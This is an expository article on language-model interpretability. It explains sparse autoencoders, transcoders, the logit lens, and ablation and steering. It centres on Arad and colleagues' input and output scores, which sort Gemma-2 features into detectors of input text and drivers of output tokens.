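# Sorting a Language Model's Features by Causal Role: Detecting Inputs and Driving Outputs

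## Background on features and the tools for studying them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. The numbers in between are the model's *activations*. People can't interpret them just by looking, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent and what they do. Many researchers start by breaking the activations into *features*, which are learned units that are each active on a small share of all text. Many of these units match something a person can name, such as a city or a kind of programming mistake.

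Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, but that text may not match the feature's effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. One feature, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it while the model continued a sentence beginning "She saw", the model produced a teacher at medium strength and broke down into "school school school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, pushes the model towards "hair", although "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it most strongly. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote fluently about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues devised one score for how well a feature detects inputs and another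 for how well it drives outputs, and these two features are at opposite ends of both scales.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. The *embedding matrix* $W_E$ has one row per token, and each row is the vector the computation starts from, which has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. The model ends with the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one column per token. The dot product of the model's final vector with a token's column is that token's score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

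Some models use *tied* embeddings, meaning a single matrix serves for both embedding and unembedding, so that $W_U = W_E^\top$. Tying is used mainly to save parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, but only about 9% in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The choice to tie roughly tracks model size. Qwen3 ties its embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep two matrices. GPT-2 and Gemma tie theirs, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 among the models that still do.

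Tying matters here because it makes a model use the same vector for "the current word is *primary*" and "the next word is *primary*", which an untied model can represent separately. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found almost no similarity between a token's input vector and its output vector (a mean cosine of 0.012, where 1 would mean the same direction). They also found that a tied model's shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. When they fitted a linear map from each matrix of the untied OLMo-1B to the shared matrix of a tied one, the mean cosine was 0.719 for the output matrix and 0.525 for the input matrix. They attribute this to early training, when the learning signal from the output side dominates, and scaling up the signal from the input side reduced the bias.

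Between the two matrices lie the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that most later work uses. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention part and then an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a plain two-step neural network). Each part reads from the stream, computes something, and writes by adding its result back in:

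$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which also read the streams at earlier positions and so carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are the model's *neurons*, and each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream.

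Since every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth is the token's original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have written. A vector that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. It can reach the unembedding matrix unchanged and raise or lower logits there, which is its *direct effect*. Later attention and MLP layers can also read it and write something else in response, which is its *indirect effect*. A vector written in layer 8 of Gemma-2 can have indirect effects through many later layers, while one written in the last layer can have only a direct effect.

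### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them poor units to study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once.

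A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, turns it into a much longer vector $a$ that is almost all zeros, and rebuilds the original from that:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero. Training minimises the error between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, and some further pressure, often a penalty on the total size of $a$, keeps the number of active entries small. Each entry of $a$ is one feature. Written out feature by feature, the second equation is

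$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the feature's *decoder direction*, the vector it contributes when active. The $i$-th row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its *encoder direction*, the vector that the SAE compares with $x$ to set $a_i$.

The method works on large models, but imperfectly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

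This training does not use the model's outputs. The SAE learns features that help reconstruct activations, whether those activations represent the word just read or help produce the next one. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because a feature's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that training does not guarantee that a feature will have any particular role.

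A *transcoder* uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and is trained to match that layer's output. It therefore approximates part of the model's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single state. A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream before the MLP and writes to the output that the MLP would add to the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the approach to trace connections through MLP layers from the weights alone. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, they found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so the different target does not seem to make features harder to interpret.

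Researchers now disagree about whether any of these extra tools are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. In an informal research essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely after all. Most of the evidence on input and output roles still concerns SAE features, and "feature" here usually means an SAE feature. But the distinction between these roles also applies to neurons, since a neuron fires under certain conditions and writes a fixed vector.

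### The logit lens, ablation and steering

The cheapest way to guess what a vector does to the output is to pretend that the rest of the model is not there. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, and called it the *logit lens*: take the residual stream from the middle of the model and apply the unembedding to it as though it were the final vector. In symbols,

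$$\ell(x) = W_U^\top\, \text{LN}(x)$$

where LN is the normalisation that the model applies just before unembedding. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing $x$ with a feature's decoder direction gives $\ell(d_i) = W_U^\top\,\text{LN}(d_i)$, and the top of that list holds the tokens the feature favours directly. For the "hair" feature the first five are all spellings of "hair" or "hairs".

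For the "primary" feature, however, the first five tokens are all spellings of "primary". The two features look alike by this test, and only the experiment distinguished them. Tying is a likely reason. In a tied model, a vector close to the embedding of "primary" automatically scores high for "primary" as an output; nostalgebraist noted the same effect in GPT-2, where the lens turns the input embedding almost exactly back into the input token. A feature that records the current word can therefore produce a lens list that looks like a prediction. "School" was not among the first five tokens, so it presumably came indirectly, from later layers that treated the current word as "primary" and supplied a word that often follows it.

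The lens has this blind spot because it covers only the direct effect. It also relies on the middle of the model using the same coordinates as the end, which is often not the case. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. To fix this, Belrose and colleagues learned a separate correction for each layer of that model in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). A 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces all the later layers with a single linear map, which gives the effect of a small change in the stream, averaged over a thousand prompts. Even this "Jacobian lens" gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Arad and colleagues found coherent logit-lens token lists for Gemma-2 features as early as layers 0 and 1, but Gemma-2 ties its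 input and output embeddings, so this may mean only that those features follow input tokens.

Interventions avoid the guesswork by changing a feature and letting the whole model run. *Ablation* sets one activation to zero. As Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, define it, this amounts to subtracting $a_i d_i$ from the residual stream once and leaving everything else alone, so that any later change is due to the feature. *Steering* goes the other way. Arad and colleagues replace $a_i$ with

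$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s \cdot a_{\max}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the largest activation of any feature at that point and $s$ is a strength that the researcher chooses. This adds $s \cdot a_{\max}\, d_i$ to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues instead *clamp* a feature, fixing it at some multiple of the highest value it normally reaches. At ten times that value, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge.

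Ablation can only remove what is present, so it measures what a feature contributes to text on which it already fires. Steering can add a feature to text where it would never have fired, at strengths that never occur in ordinary use, so a striking steering result is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does. Both operations act through the decoder direction. The encoder matters only because it sets the original size of $a_i$, so Liu and Deng warn that ablation is the wrong test for claims about what a feature detects.

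### Labels from top-activating texts

Researchers usually name a feature from the passages that activate it most, rather than from the lens or an intervention. They run the model and its SAE over a large body of text, collect those passages, and have a person or another language model summarise what they share. Templeton and colleagues, for example, show passages from the 20 that most strongly activate each feature. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a proposed description matched around a thousand passages per feature. For the four features they examined most closely, passages with strong activations nearly always fitted the description.

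A label made this way can describe a feature's inputs correctly without establishing its effects. In the SAE equations, the activation $a_i$ depends on the encoder direction and a bias, but not on the decoder direction $d_i$. Replacing $d_i$ with another vector would therefore change the effect of steering but leave the list of top-activating passages the same. In a trained SAE the two directions are related, because the decoder has to help rebuild the activations on which the feature fires. The label is therefore a reasonable first guess about the feature's effect, but that guess needs to be tested.

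Sometimes the guess is right. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. They called it a code error feature, but noted that these observations did not show that it influenced the model, so they tested this by clamping it. The model invented an error message when they forced the feature high on correct code, and predicted the output the code would have given without the bug when they forced it low on faulty code. In other cases the label leaves out the effect entirely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when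 that neuron fires does not mention John.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition needs an account of when each feature is active and a separate account of its downstream effects, and that the two should agree. Arad and colleagues propose that for most features only one side is prominent. They call a feature an *input feature* if it mainly captures patterns in the text the model has read, and an *output feature* if it mainly influences the tokens the model generates. This raises the question of whether features come in two kinds or only vary by degree. If the kinds are real, researchers need a way to tell them apart that does not rely on top-activating texts. The lens alone is not enough, since it could not separate "primary" from "hair". People use features for steering and for *monitoring*, which means reading a model's activity to detect something without changing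 it. Monitoring may call for input features and steering for output features.

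## Two directions in every feature, and two kinds of feature

Every SAE feature has an encoder direction on its input side and a decoder direction on its output side, whether it is called an "input feature" or an "output feature". This follows from the equations of an SAE, so no experiment could overturn it. Arad and colleagues further propose that features in trained models specialise, as detectors or as drivers of the output. This could be false, because a feature might matter equally on both sides.

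### Keys and values

The two-sided description comes from work on MLP neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, left out the bias terms and wrote an MLP layer as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is a simple function that sets negative values to zero. Each neuron has a *key* $k_i$, which the layer compares with the incoming vector, and a *value* $v_i$, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the key detects a pattern in the text so far and that the value encodes the tokens likely to come next. One of their illustrations is a neuron that activates on descriptions of a period of time ending in "a", with a value that favours "while".

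Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 of its 65,536 neurons, they collected the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers the passages often shared a last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic. To test the values, the researchers found each value's top token with what amounts to a logit lens and compared it with the token that came next in the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

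A rate of 3.5% is low, but the test is demanding because it compares a single token with a single passage. Some neurons score much higher. One in layer 15 has "part" as its value's top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its 50 top passages, including one that reads "owing in large part". That neuron both detects a context and promotes the word that completes it, so it does not specialise in either role. The near-zero rate in the lower layers is harder to interpret. The neurons there may be detectors with little direct influence on the output or, as Geva and colleagues suggest, the lens may fail at that depth.

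Researchers now describe SAE features in the same way. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) call the encoder direction a "key feature" and the decoder direction a "value feature". Liu and Deng define a feature as the pair of directions, whereas earlier work usually defined it as the decoder direction alone. They point out that either direction may be interpretable without the other. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe features as "representations, retrospectively, and actions, prospectively", and propose gradient SAEs, whose training also accounts for a feature's effect on the model's predictions.

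The analogy with neurons is imperfect. A neuron reads the stream before the MLP and adds its value afterwards, but an SAE's encoder and decoder both work at a single point. Liu and Deng find that the encoder and decoder directions align closely in SAEs for Gemma-2. A neuron also adds its value to the stream itself, whereas an SAE only describes a vector the model has already produced. Its decoder direction changes the stream only when a researcher changes the feature's activation.

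Even so, a feature's encoder and decoder can point to different tokens. Lee and colleagues traced features of GPT-2 Small backwards from the encoder and forwards from the decoder, and listed 25 tokens each way. On average, the encoder lists covered 39% of the tokens on which a feature fired most strongly, but only 2% of the tokens that steering promoted most. The decoder lists covered 26% and 15% respectively. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so a difference between those embeddings can't explain the gap.

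### Why a good reader can be a poor writer

Even for a single signal, the best direction for reading may not be the best one for writing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example from brain recording. Suppose two sensors record

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ is the signal of interest and $n$ is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the ideal reading direction is $w = (1, -1)$. Its two weights are equally large, yet the second sensor contains no $s$ at all. The weight on $x_2$ is there to cancel $n$. When $s$ rises by one unit, only $x_1$ changes, so $s$ appears in the data along $a = (1, 0)$. Haufe and colleagues call $w$ a *filter* and $a$ a *pattern*.

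Now suppose someone tries to raise $s$ by adding the filter, scaled by $c$. The readings become

$$(s + n + c,\; n - c)$$

which also disturbs $x_2$. The sensors would give exactly these readings if $s$ had risen by $2c$ and $n$ had fallen by $c$. Adding $c$ times the pattern gives $(s + n + c,\; n)$, which raises $s$ by $c$ and changes nothing else. But the pattern is a poor reader, because $a \cdot x = s + n$. If $s$ and $n$ are independent and vary equally, this sum has a correlation of only 0.71 with $s$.

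A formula converts the filter into the pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\text{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, if $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$,

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

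and dividing by $\text{Var}(w \cdot x) = \sigma_s^2$ gives $(1, 0)$. For several signals at once the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, with one filter in each column of $W$, one pattern in each column of $A$, and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ the covariance of the extracted signals. Filter and pattern point the same way only if multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ leaves the direction of $w$ unchanged, as it does when the measurements are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

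Superposition makes the same problem hard to avoid in language models. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions, so a good encoder direction has to pick up its own feature while cancelling the features that overlap with it. In the example, $n$ behaves like a second feature that writes along $(1, 1)$. A clean reader for $s$ has to be perpendicular to $(1, 1)$, which rules out $(1, 0)$. This doesn't imply that features specialise, because $s$ can be both read and written perfectly, using a different direction for each.

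*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes attempts to change which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows, such as answering in JSON or in plain text. Adding the direction that best separated the two cases raised the measure of success only from 0.132 to 0.156, while adding the average of four probe directions raised it to 0.530. The best direction for telling the cases apart is therefore not necessarily the best one to add. But the probe directions also tell the cases apart, so the result does not show that such directions are generally bad for steering.

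*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more complete failure. None of seven methods for choosing a steering direction consistently improved the model's accuracy on new questions. One method used the difference between the average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers. That difference points along the pattern, so choosing a filter by mistake can't fully explain the failure. The evaluations were small. The probe may detect whether the model knows the answer, in which case adding a vector would not supply the missing knowledge.

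### Measurement and intervention directions

A pattern summarises how activations vary with a signal, but not what the model does with them. Park, Choe and Veitch also consider the model's output in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). The hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. They distinguish a measurement version, in which a linear probe can detect the concept, from an intervention version, in which adding a vector can change it. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption to justify probes, SAEs and steering vectors.

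The theory covers the last step of a language model, in which the final vector $\lambda$ for the text so far meets an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

Park and colleagues define a concept, such as male-to-female, through pairs of words that differ only in that respect. Suppose $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and the other differences all point along one direction $\bar\gamma$. Then $\bar\gamma$ is the measurement direction, because if the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to $\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma$.

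The intervention direction $\bar\lambda$ comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding it makes female words more likely relative to their male counterparts, and leaves unchanged the odds for any concept that can vary independently, such as the language of the text. It therefore has to satisfy

$$\bar\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

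for the measurement direction $\bar\gamma_Z$ of every such concept $Z$. These conditions do not make $\bar\lambda$ parallel to $\bar\gamma$. As with the sensors, adding the measurement direction itself would disturb every other concept whose measurement direction is not perpendicular to it.

Nor does the ordinary angle between two directions show how closely they are related. A linear change of coordinates can alter the angles between token vectors while a matching change to the context vectors keeps every output probability the same, so training does not settle which angles are meaningful. Park and colleagues instead choose an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and call it the *causal inner product*. It links the two directions, and their estimate of it gives

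$$\bar\lambda = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This formula has an inverse where Haufe's has none, because the covariance is now that of the vectors that do the reading. The two methods agree on the sensors. There the readers are $(1, -1)$ for $s$ and $(0, 1)$ for $n$, the counterpart of $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the sum of their outer products, and

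$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and 26 appeared to have a common direction. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male-to-female direction did not. When the researchers added the converted male-to-female vector to the representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. In a set of similar contexts, the same vector did not change the relative likelihood of "king" and "King".

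These results concern only the model's final vector. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where most SAEs sit, to later work. The perpendicular directions may also be less meaningful than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and a related one, reports that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

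In a 2026 successor, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues call the common practice of adding a probe vector $\beta$ to a representation a "basic type mismatch", because a probe measures representations and is not itself one. Their alternative, *dual steering*, adds $\beta$ to the average unembedding vector under the model's current predictions, then finds the representation that would produce the new average. For a small step, this amounts to adding a multiple of $\text{Cov}(\gamma \mid \lambda)^{-1}\beta$, which is the earlier conversion with each token weighted by its current probability. The right vector to add therefore depends on the text. They prove that dual steering reaches a chosen probe reading with the least change to the output distribution, measured by KL divergence from the original. In one Gemma-3-4B example, it moved probability from "maintain"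 to "maintains", whereas adding the probe directly also moved some to the unrelated word "to".

The evidence for intermediate layers is rougher. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) compared single coordinates of the residual stream in four models: those whose signs best detect a concept, and those that the unembedding matrix associates with producing it. The rank correlation was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the two sets barely overlap. Flipping the signs of the detecting coordinates lowered the logits of the concept's tokens, but forcing the coordinates towards their expected signs did not raise those logits.

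To produce a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues added its writing pattern inside the attention layers, just before the matrix that maps their results into the stream. This put the concept into fluent text 60–77% of the time. Since they did not add the pattern directly to the stream, this is only indirect evidence about which stream coordinates write the concept. A coordinate that detects one concept may also help produce another, so the finding supports separate reading and writing directions for each concept rather than units that specialise in reading or writing.

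### Four senses of "writing"

Whether features specialise also depends on what counts as writing. In the narrowest sense, a feature writes by promoting tokens directly, the effect the logit lens measures.

A feature can also promote tokens through later layers. For a feature in layer $l$, Lee and colleagues express the change in the logits $y$ per unit of activation as

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = W_U^\top \left[\,\prod_{k>l} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\right] d_i$$

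where $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ describe how the outputs of layer $k$'s attention and MLP parts respond to a small change in their inputs. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route through the network. The term that contains only identity matrices is the direct effect, and all the others are indirect. The two senses can give different answers for the same feature, as they do for Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature.

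A feature's output can also redirect attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and the matches determine where it gets its information. (These keys are separate from the keys of MLP neurons.) Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder direction by a head's query and key matrices to estimate how the active feature changes what its own position attends to and how strongly later positions attend to that position. The indirect effect already includes any resulting change in the logits, but a list of promoted tokens may describe such a feature badly because the outcome depends on the text at the positions involved.

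In the weakest sense, every active feature writes, because its direction is present in the stream. A later layer could use that direction, even if no layer does. A probe could also find it, but a successful probe shows only that the information is available. Having a decoder direction guarantees nothing more than this availability, whereas an output feature, as Arad and colleagues use the term, has to influence the tokens that the model generates.

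### What would show that features specialise

The claim that features specialise has to be comparative: strong detectors tend to be weak drivers, and vice versa. Even an output feature has to activate on something, or it would never have an effect, though what activates it may not be a simple pattern in the text. And because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, most of what it learns to detect should affect its predictions somewhere, although an SAE may also pick out directions that the model does not use.

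Testing this requires measuring how well each feature's activation tracks a property of the input and how much changing the feature affects the output. If there are two kinds, features from the same layer should form two clusters, with few in between and few strong on both measurements. A feature should also stay in its cluster when researchers change the prompts, the steering strength or the method of measurement. If specialisation is a matter of degree, features should spread out continuously, with one measurement tending to fall as the other rises, and any boundary would be the researcher's choice. The claim would be false if the two measurements were unrelated or rose together, as they do in the "part" neuron, or if features regularly changed roles from one text to another.

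Features have to be compared within a layer because those in early layers are close to the input tokens and those in late layers are close to the output. Pooling features from the whole network could produce two groups even if no layer contained both. Cutoffs can also create groups, since dividing any continuous measure at its median gives two equal halves. Liu and Deng use medians from a reference layer to decide which features have a coherent set of associated tokens, and they acknowledge that none of their three metrics has a natural cutoff.

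The output measurement can also understate or overstate a feature's effect. If it captures only direct effects, a feature that works through later layers can look like a pure detector. If the steering is strong enough, almost any vector will change the output, so researchers need to compare each feature with a random vector of the same size.

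## Input scores and output scores

The term "output feature" comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), where it means a feature that causes some easily described property of the model's output. Their example, in layer 32 of Gemma-2 9B, makes the model write words related to reputation. It is harder to describe what activates this feature. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, so a full account of its inputs would have to explain how the model predicts one. Paulo and colleagues described features in ordinary language. Arad and colleagues considered such descriptions too error-prone and used lists of tokens instead, which let them give every feature two numerical scores.

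### How to compute the scores

Both scores use the same list of tokens, $\ell$. It contains the 20 tokens with the highest values when the logit lens is applied to the feature's decoder direction.

The input score also needs sentences on which the feature fires strongly. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 per feature from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature activations. In each sentence they found the token with the highest activation, and $T$ is the collection of those tokens. The score is the share of them that appear on the list:

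$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

If the strongest token is on the list in 40 of a feature's 50 sentences, the feature's input score is 40/50 = 0.8. Repeated tokens evidently count each time, because the "primary" feature's score of 0.822 matches 37 out of 45 sentences, and a list of 20 tokens can't contain 37 different ones.

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The amplification uses the steering formula given earlier with $s = 10$, so it adds ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. In each run, the researchers find the listed token that the model ranks highest, and note its rank $r$ and probability $p$. With $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary,

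$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Suppose the best listed token normally has rank 5,120 and probability 0.00001, and amplification takes it to rank 1 and probability 0.6. Then

$$P_{\text{normal}} = 0.98 \times 0.00001 = 0.0000098, \qquad P_{\text{amplified}} = 0.999996 \times 0.6 \approx 0.6$$

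and the output score is about 0.6. The first term is usually this small on a neutral prompt, so the researchers can leave it out and run the model only once per feature.

Weighting by rank makes almost no difference to the output score. A token at rank $r$ cannot have a probability above $1/r$, because $r - 1$ other tokens are at least as likely. Any token with a probability of 0.01 or more is therefore in the top 100, where the weight is at least 0.9996. In practice, the output score is the increase in one token's probability. If amplifying a feature gave three spellings of "hair" a probability of 0.3 each, the score would be 0.3, although the model would write some form of "hair" 90% of the time.

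### High input scores early, high output scores late

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, a total of 2,600 features in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. The features came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for these models, in the version with about 16,000 features per layer. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low in the layers between, and the researchers suggest that these features may play intermediate roles.

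The two features from the start of this report follow the pattern. The "primary" feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of about 0.000005. The "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. When the researchers plotted one score against the other, most features had a clear value on one and a value near zero on the other.

The study covers one model family and one collection of SAEs, which Arad and colleagues list as a limitation. They also note that all their features come from the residual stream, so features of attention or MLP outputs might divide differently. They amplified one feature at a time, which leaves out effects that depend on several features acting together.

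### Features that score high on both

A few features have high input and output scores. The table compares five of these hybrids, all from Gemma-2 2B, with the "primary" and "hair" features.

| Tokens at the top of the list | Layer | Input score | Output score | Word that steering added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| primary | 8 | 0.822 | 0.000005 | school |
| hair | 22 | 0 | 0.808 | hair |
| have, has | 3 | 0.911 | 0.126 | been |
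| enter, entered | 13 | 0.778 | 0.387 | into |
| long | 17 | 0.867 | 0.354 | term |
| contact | 18 | 0.867 | 0.215 | lenses |
| mission | 20 | 0.867 | 0.299 | statement |

When the researchers amplified the "contact" feature, the model wrote "lenses" over and over, as though the previous word had been "contact". The other four hybrids also added a word that commonly follows the one they detect. The "primary" feature behaved the same way when it produced "school", yet its output score is near zero.

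The difference probably comes from the features' token lists. "Lenses" is 18th of the 20 tokens on the "contact" feature's list, so it counts towards the output score. "School" is presumably missing from the "primary" feature's list. If the lists had held 15 tokens instead of 20, "lenses" would not have counted, and the "contact" feature would probably have looked like a pure input feature. At least some hybrids may therefore be input features whose usual next word happens to be on their list.

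Arad and colleagues checked this pattern across many features with pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two words go together:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

This measure is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when less often. The researchers computed it between each feature's top listed token and the tokens the model wrote under steering. Features with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1 had a negative average value. These features tend to make the model write the top token, and a word seldom follows itself in ordinary text. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher values, whatever their output score.

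This is better evidence for two kinds of effect than the scores alone. Amplifying a feature with a high input score seems to make the model process the current word as a different one, and the rest of the network then produces a fitting continuation. Amplifying a typical output feature directly promotes the named word. The analysis covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model because it required pairs that already had a value for a small corpus of web text. Arad and colleagues conclude that hybrids may be less suitable for steering despite their output scores.

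### One list for both sides

The input score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens that its decoder direction favours. It does not use the encoder direction, which determines when the feature fires. Replacing the decoder direction with an unrelated one could therefore lower the score from 0.8 to 0 without changing what the feature detects. In trained SAEs, the decoder direction is a usable stand-in for the encoder direction, though less so in some layers. Liu and Deng measured an average cosine of about 0.8 between the two in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers.

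A feature can be an excellent detector and still have an input score of zero if the tokens it promotes differ from those that activate it. This seems common. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an automated agent that describes what activates a feature and, separately, what the feature promotes. It tests each description and revises those that do poorly. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on terms for currencies and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Another fires on "tourism" and promotes places such as Malibu and Kauai. If their logit-lens lists also consist of places, their input scores would not count the currency or tourism terms they detect.

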